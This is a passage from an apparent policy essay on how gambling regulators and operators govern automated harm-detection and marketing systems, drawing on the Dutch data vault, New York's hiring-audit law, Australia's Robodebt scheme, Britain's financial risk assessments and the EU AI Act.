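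The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, has more detailed data but leaves more decisions to operators. Since the Netherlands opened its online market in October 2021, every operator has had to copy standardised records of its customers' play into a database that the regulator can read remotely, often called a data vault in the industry. The regulator can check, for instance, whether an operator's young customers are losing unusually large amounts, without asking the operator for a report. It can then investigate and impose a fine.

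The records contain codes instead of names, so the regulator can't phone a customer who is in trouble. The operator is responsible for monitoring individuals and intervening. The regulator's market reports also count accounts, and one person may have several. The vault is therefore better suited to finding careless operators than harmed customers.

The three countries have automated different parts of the work. Germany's central files block deposits, the Dutch vault gives the regulator evidence, and Spain's model would estimate who is at risk. Spain's system is the only one in which the regulator's own judgement of what harm looks like would determine which customers operators must act on.

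### Whether the regulator answers for its model's mistakes

If the Spanish model misses a customer who then loses her savings, her operator can say that it ran the official test and she passed. This is a better excuse than blaming a supplier, because the operator chose its supplier but would have to use the regulator's model. The DGOJ would have chosen the variables, the training data and the method, and much the same choices make a commercial supplier responsible for its product.

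A regulator is accountable to parliament, the courts and public auditors, but a customer would find it hard to recover money from the regulator. Spanish law allows people to claim compensation for harm caused by public services even when nobody was at fault. A customer would still have to prove that a flag would have prevented her losses, and Graham Calvert's claim failed on this point.

Operators that use the same model may also all miss the same harmed customers. Suppose a harmed customer plays at three sites whose models each miss 20% of such people. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss her only 0.8% of the time. If the sites shared one model and her play looked similar on each, the figure would be close to 20%. Sharing a model therefore removes any protection that comes from using different ones, although the real difference would be smaller than in this example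 because different models that use the same markers tend to make similar mistakes.

A common model would nevertheless prevent operators from lowering their number of flags by choosing a convenient definition of harm, and would let the regulator compare operators fairly. France's regulator can already check operators' figures against those of its own algorithm. It also fined an operator €500,000 in July 2026 for failing to identify high-risk players (Evans, 2026, *ANJ fines unnamed operator €500,000 for not identifying high-risk players*). But a regulator would find such a penalty harder to justify if it had supplied the model.

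It is probably fairest for the regulator to answer for the model and for the operator to answer for everything else it knew. The operator should also answer for feeding the model incomplete data or ignoring a message in which the customer said she couldn't stop. The regulator should publish how many harmed people its model misses, and someone else should check the figure, because an organisation that designed a model has reasons not to find fault with it. Spain's data protection review is a modest example of such a check.

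### What New York's audit law achieved

Regulators could also require operators to have their systems audited and to publish the results. New York City has tried this with software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

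The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result, keep using the tool and still comply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The 373 without audit reports did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and the law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so an employer can decide that its managers have enough discretion and publish nothing, and outsiders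 can't tell whether it was right.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% didn't reach the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

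Relying on complaints worked badly because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, just as gamblers whom a model fails to flag don't know their scores. Gambling regulators have some advantages over New York's. They can demand operators' records and revoke their licences, and they have a list of every licensed operator, so one that failed to submit an audit would be easy to identify.

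If only autonomous decisions required an audit, an operator could avoid one by having an employee approve every recommendation and claiming that a person decides. A gambling audit law should therefore cover any system that scores customers for harm, whether or not staff make the final decision. It also needs a measure that operators can't choose, such as the share of self-excluded customers whom the system flagged at least a week before they excluded themselves, together with the share of other customers it flagged.

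Percy and colleagues warn that complicated procedures can encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking. Audits would also be a heavy burden for a small bookmaker, which has too few self-excluded customers for a useful test. If the bookmaker uses a supplier's model, the regulator could have one auditor test that model on the combined records of all the operators that use it. Checks at each bookmaker would then only need to cover the threshold and what staff do with the flags.

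## Conditions for handing a decision to a system

Audits examine a system that is already making decisions. Someone should authorise the system to make them before it starts, but this step is easy to skip. For example, a supplier's update may add an option to apply recommendations automatically, which an administrator turns on, or overloaded reviewers may gradually stop reading the files. In both cases, the operator has no record of anyone approving the change, and the regulator has nobody to question about it.

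The operator can instead treat the transfer as a decision that needs its own justification. A named manager would write down which decision the system is to take over, how well staff make it now, what mistakes the system is likely to make and who would suffer from them. The comparison with staff matters because a system that gets two in three pauses wrong may still be acceptable if staff are wrong just as often and act nine hours later.

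### Sorting decisions by the cost of a mistake

How much justification is needed to hand a decision to a system depends on whether the operator can reverse a mistake, who bears the loss, and whether the operator profits from the mistake. A checker can also use the operator's financial interest to decide which mistakes to look for. An operator loses revenue when it pauses deposits and gains revenue when it sends bonuses, so it has a reason to impose too few pauses and send too many bonuses.

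| Decision | Can the operator undo a mistake? | Who bears the cost? | Does the operator profit from mistakes? | A reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning message | Almost completely | The customer, who loses a few seconds | Only if it sends a message when a stronger step was needed | The system may act alone |
| Deposit pause | Mostly, if the pause is short | The customer, who loses an evening's play or, if the system misses her, perhaps her savings | Yes, from the pauses it fails to impose | The system may act alone for some hours, then a person reviews the case |
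| Account closure | Partly, since the customer may have moved to an unlicensed site | The customer | Sometimes, if it closes accounts that lose it money | A person decides, and the system may pause the account meanwhile |
| Withheld withdrawal | Only if the customer hasn't gambled the money away | The customer | Yes, it holds her money and may win it back | The system may hold the money briefly, and a person needs evidence to keep it longer |
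| Bonus offer | Only by refunding what the customer loses | The customer, and perhaps her family | Yes | The system may act alone only if it excludes customers with markers of harm |

A bonus needs stricter conditions than a short pause. It is the only one of the five actions in the table that encourages the customer to lose money, and the operator gains when a bonus goes to someone who should not have received it. These reasons apply even though a bonus seems milder than every action except a warning message, since the customer can ignore it and operators already let software send offers.

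British experience with another automatic check supports matching the action to the strength of the evidence. Operators must search public records for signs of serious debt, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) reach £150 in 30 days. Webster and Sutcliffe, two Gambling Commission officials, warn in their review *Financial vulnerability checks* (2026) that some automated responses to a county court judgment may be too strong. Such a judgment orders someone to pay a debt, which may be small or disputed. They point out that operators don't have to stop the account, and suggest an automatic deposit limit while staff find out how serious the debt is.

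### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government automated a decision without asking what its staff's checks had been for. From about July 2015 to November 2019, it used the scheme to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. Compliance officers had previously done parts of this work by hand, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. If tax records suggested that someone had earned more than she reported, an officer could ask her for payslips or get payroll records from her employer. This was slow, but it could establish what she had earned in each fortnight, which determined her benefit.

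Justice Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the automated process replaced much of that enquiry with an average. It took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and then claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would count A$1,000 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

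The system then sent her a request to explain the difference. If she didn't respond, or her answer left gaps, it used the average for the missing information, and the department could demand the resulting debt. It could take the money from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. She now had to prove that she hadn't been overpaid, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years earlier. Checking this had previously been the officials' job. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported the Ombudsman's finding that the project had "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual.

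The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. The system therefore left out the enquiry that could make a debt lawful. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

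The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, readily identified people to criticise. Officials had told Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan needed a change in the law. He then took a proposal to Cabinet that said it didn't. The inquiry found that he "chose not to inquire" why the advice had changed, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

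The inquiry also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not. One of the two had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

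The government was easier to hold liable than its officials. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021, before the inquiry published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Lawyers for the victims then brought a new claim, and in June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. No court ruled on the new claim. Beach noted it would have required difficult inferences about what individual officials knew, but thought holding the government liable for their conduct would have been "smooth sailing".

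Ministers expected the measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The administrators expect to pay the last claims by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so its failure could not be blamed on unpredictable machine learning. An online casino could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if its software guessed a customer's income from her postcode and withheld her winnings until she sent payslips. She would have to disprove the guess while the casino kept her money. The operator should have to show why it needs the documents before it withholds anything.

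Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would make good conditions for handing any decision to a system. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to get it reviewed, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The inquiry also recommended that departments genuinely consult front-line staff when designing a new programme. At a gambling operator, those staff include the compliance employees who phone customers, who are likely to know which mistakes their calls prevent.

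### Transferring a decision in stages

An operator that wants its system to pause deposits without waiting for staff can begin with what software engineers call shadow mode, in which the system records what it would have done but takes no action. Staff go on deciding as before. They shouldn't see the system's scores, because they might copy them, and their agreement with the system would then prove little.

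After a month, the system would have paused 400 customers, and staff have paused 300. They agree on 220. Experienced reviewers examine the other 260 cases and phone the customers where necessary:

| Who wanted to pause the customer | Cases | Pause justified | Pause not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Only staff | 80 | 50 | 30 |

Handing the whole decision to the system would protect 100 customers whom staff missed, but would no longer protect 50 whom staff had found. The operator would do better to keep the staff and add the system's pauses. It should also check a sample of the 220 cases on which staff and the system agreed, since both may misread a wealthy customer in the same way.

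Shadow mode can't show how customers react to a pause, such as whether they calm down or open an account elsewhere. The next stage is therefore a limited release. The operator could let the system decide when to pause customers in a randomly chosen tenth of the customer base, for no more than 24 hours, and keep the existing process for everyone else. If the two groups' later losses differ, the pauses are probably the reason. The trial would provide evidence that the Norwegian and Swedish studies of phone calls didn't.

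Even a successful trial may be too small to reveal rare mistakes. If reviewers check 300 automatic pauses and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases checked. The high threshold in the earlier example leads to 24,700 pauses a month, which could include up to about 247 serious errors.

Caps limit the damage from errors that the trial didn't find. The operator could stop the system from extending its own pauses, from pausing the same customer more than twice a month without a person's approval, or from pausing withdrawals. A marketing system needs caps too, such as a limit on the total value of bonuses it can give any one customer.

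Before the full release, the operator should also set triggers for returning the decision to people, such as reviewers lifting more than 70% of pauses in a week or the number of flags suddenly falling by a quarter. A manager who sets these triggers in advance can't explain away a bad result as easily as one who waits to see it. The operator must also keep enough trained staff after the system goes live to take the work back, because the triggers are useless without them.

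Incident reports show mistakes that the operator's own figures leave out. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. A gambling operator could similarly send every successful complaint about an automatic action to the manager who approved handing that decision to the system. The operator should also report serious faults to the regulator, which can warn other operators that use the same software.

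The operator should have to get fresh approval after a major change. Routine retraining needn't count as major if the new version passes a test that the operator agreed in advance. But letting the system close accounts instead of pausing them is a new transfer of authority, even if the model stays the same. Using a bingo site's model on people who bet on football is also a new transfer, as is raising the threshold enough to change who receives protection.

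### Britain's financial risk assessments

The British regulator is introducing financial risk assessments in roughly this way. The assessments use data from credit reference agencies, which lenders consult, to find out whether a high-spending online gambler has serious money problems, such as defaults or large arrears. High net deposits trigger the check automatically, but the operator decides how to respond to the result. The assessment is therefore decision support, unless the operator also automates its response.

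A pilot of financial risk assessments with some of the largest operators began in September 2024. In its second stage, credit reference agencies made about 1.7 million assessments of about 860,000 accounts, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission hails better-than-expected results in financial risk assessment pilot*. Like a system in shadow mode, the pilot had no effect on customers. Helen Rhodes (2026) writes in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that no operator acted against any customer because of an assessment.

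Under the proposed thresholds, fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment. The agencies could complete 97% of these assessments without asking the customer for anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected. An operator with a million active accounts would need at most 30,000 assessments. About 900 of these would require another method, such as a request for documents, compared with about 6,000 under the government's estimate.

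The pilot also revealed a fault in the operators' own procedures. Some had let customers register with an initial instead of a full first name, or with a commercial address, so the agencies couldn't match them to a credit record. Evans (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* that the regulator has since warned operators about these identity checks. Such faults are better discovered before the results affect anyone.

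Customers in the pilot were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. This is a good reason to look for financial trouble among high spenders, but it doesn't show that gambling caused their debts. The pilot also couldn't test whether an operator's response would help, because nobody acted on the results.

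On 7 July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments in stages. *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) gives the thresholds.

| Stage | Net deposits that trigger a check, age 25 and over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Interim | Not yet set | Not yet set |
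| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Only the largest operators will take part in the first stage, and fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed the £5,000 threshold. Operators won't face enforcement in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment, provided they meet their existing duties. This may make them less likely to close every flagged account to protect themselves, a reaction Rhodes had warned against. But it also weakens their incentive to help a customer they know is in debt. The existing duties limit this problem, because an operator that ignores other strong indicators of harm can still lose its licence.

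The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry trade body, says that the pilot produced inconsistent results, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. Rhodes (2026) replies in a later post, *Financial risk assessments update*, that when agencies disagree, the most likely reasons are that one has underestimated the customer's difficulties or updated its records at a different time. She gives no figures. If she is right, inconsistent data will mostly lead operators to miss people in trouble, which is still a serious fault in a system meant to protect them.

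The plan doesn't say what the first stage must achieve before the thresholds fall. The public-records checks described earlier show the risk of this. Their threshold fell from £500 to £150 on 28 February 2025, six months after they began, but the regulator didn't publish its initial findings on the £500 stage until May 2026. It may have seen useful data sooner, but nobody has a reason to wait for the results if a stage ends on a fixed date. The assessments don't yet have a starting date. In November 2026 the regulator named the groups that will help prepare them and said it would confirm the first stage's timetable at the end of the year, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*.

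### Four ways to regulate the transfer

A regulator could require operators to get permission before a system takes over a decision. Prior approval is most useful when nobody will complain about a mistake, as when a harm-detection model misses a customer. It also protects careful operators from competitors that launch untested systems. If 150 operators each made four applications a year, and each application took one official a week to examine, the regulator would need about 13 officials. Delay is a bigger problem than staffing, because a supplier that found a fault would need permission to correct it. The regulator could instead examine urgent corrections after suppliers have installed them.

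Alternatively, the regulator could leave the method to operators and judge them by outcomes. This gives operators room to find something better than the regulator would have prescribed. It also applies the same standard to staff and software, so an operator gains nothing by describing an autonomous decision as advice. The Malta Gaming Authority calls its supervision outcomes-focused in *MGA enhances regulatory oversight and outlines 2026 supervisory priorities*. But the regulator has to measure the outcome, and this is difficult. An operator can raise the number of customers it contacts by sending mass emails, and some customers who stop losing heavily on one site may only have moved to another.

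Malta has also tried voluntary principles. In September 2026, its gambling and digital innovation regulators launched an AI Gaming Charter that stresses human oversight and covers the environmental impact of AI (Evans, 2026, *Malta's AI guidance flags human oversight alongside gambling innovation*). When the gambling regulator consulted on the draft, it said that following the charter would not be a regulatory obligation. The charter's subjects include customer service, marketing, compliance and fraud prevention (Focus Gaming News, *Malta gambling regulator launches consultation on AI Gaming Charter*).

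The best argument for such a charter is speed. The two regulators announced it in April 2026 and published it five months later, whereas EU lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024 and its rules for high-risk systems still don't apply. Portanier (2026), a lawyer who advises on gaming, adds in *Malta Sets the Pace* that voluntary guidance lets operators help shape principles that reflect how they work. Operators may also be franker about their systems' faults if an admission can't lead to a fine. But a charter depends on goodwill, which is least reliable where the operator profits from mistakes. It could improve the wording of warning messages but probably won't stop a bookmaker from sending its most profitable bonus.

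Bans suit practices that no amount of testing or review would make acceptable. They can also make a useful system safer to introduce. British operators will be allowed to use financial risk assessments only for regulatory purposes, not commercial ones. Without this rule, a bookmaker could use credit data to pick out customers who could afford to lose more. However, a ban on a purpose is hard to enforce because an inspector has to work out why a system selected a customer. Inspectors can more easily check a ban on a specific act, such as sending a bonus to any customer whose risk score is above 80.

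A regulator can combine these approaches according to how serious a mistake would be. Voluntary principles may be enough for warning messages. Duties judged by outcomes suit short pauses, where the operator needs to act quickly and can correct its mistakes. Automatic closures and long holds on withdrawals justify requiring prior approval. A ban is simplest for bonuses to customers with strong markers of harm, and Britain already has one.

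### Whether the EU AI Act treats harm detection as high-risk

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires developers of high-risk systems to assess them against its requirements before putting them on the market. In most cases, developers do this assessment themselves and don't need a regulator's permission. Lawyers disagree about whether gambling harm detection is high-risk, but the Act's wording mostly suggests that it isn't.

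Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of how people use it. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Under essential services, it covers only public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. A system that detects gambling harm probably doesn't match any use on the list unless it infers customers' emotions.

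Under Article 6(3), a system that profiles people is always high-risk if Annex III already covers it. Developers of covered systems can sometimes claim an exemption, for instance because the software performs only a narrow procedural task, but profiling removes that exemption. A harm-detection model certainly profiles people, but the clause doesn't add gambling to the Annex III list.

A system can also be high-risk because it belongs to a type of product in Annex I, such as toys, lifts or medical devices, that needs an independent safety assessment. Software sold to diagnose gambling disorder might count as a medical device. A supplier that claims only to detect risky play can probably avoid that classification, even if its model is identical.

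The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the annex's eight existing areas. To cover harm detection, it would have to argue that online betting is an essential service, so lawmakers would probably need to amend the Act instead. They amended it in 2026, but to postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for Annex I products.

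The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people already apply to gambling, whether or not a system is high-risk. Portanier expects that any large operator will have to align with the Act, as it must for its recruitment software, for example. But gambling regulators would probably have to set their own requirements for testing, logging and human oversight in harm detection, as Gibraltar's draft begins to do.

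### Whether strict conditions would slow protection and spare marketing

Conditions take time to meet, and the delay does the most harm when the system would have protected people. Suppose the marketing team could launch a new bonus system in an afternoon, but automatic pauses that would stop 40 customers a month from losing £1,000 each had to go through a six-month trial first. If the trial withheld the pauses from everyone, those customers would lose £240,000 in total.

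Britain's financial risk assessments partly support this objection. The government proposed them in 2023, and as of early December 2026 they still have no start date. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that customers in financial difficulty may continue to receive offers if nobody identifies them. It has spent these years testing a check on customers' debts but has not required a comparable pilot of the systems that choose which bonuses customers receive.

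This is a reason to apply the conditions to marketing too, and to make them stricter there. A rule that covered only harm detection would leave out the use of customers' records for profit.

Marketing teams already run trials, so they would find much of the testing easy. The operator whose tests led it to send a £10 bonus on payday night could have used the same trial to record how much each group of customers later lost and how many showed markers of harm. Before letting the system send the offer by itself, the operator would have to show that the extra customers the offer attracted weren't mostly people who had been trying to stop gambling.

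Protective systems can also start with actions that need little proof. A new model might not be accurate enough to pause deposits, but from the first day it could stop bonuses to everyone it flags. A customer flagged by mistake misses a £10 offer, which matters less than keeping the offer away from someone in trouble. Rhodes includes reduced marketing among the possible responses to a financial risk assessment, so operators could start with that while they learn whether stronger measures help.

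During a limited release, some customers outside the trial will still lose money that a pause would have saved. The operator can reduce these losses by ending the trial early if the results are clearly good, and by keeping its existing staff and fixed limits in place until then. The regulator can help by setting itself a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to decide on a protective system that only imposes short pauses. To qualify for this faster process, the operator should have to show what the system does to customers, since a bookmaker could describe software that closes winning accounts as a safer-gambling tool. If the regulator can't examine every application at once, it should examine protective systems before marketing systems.
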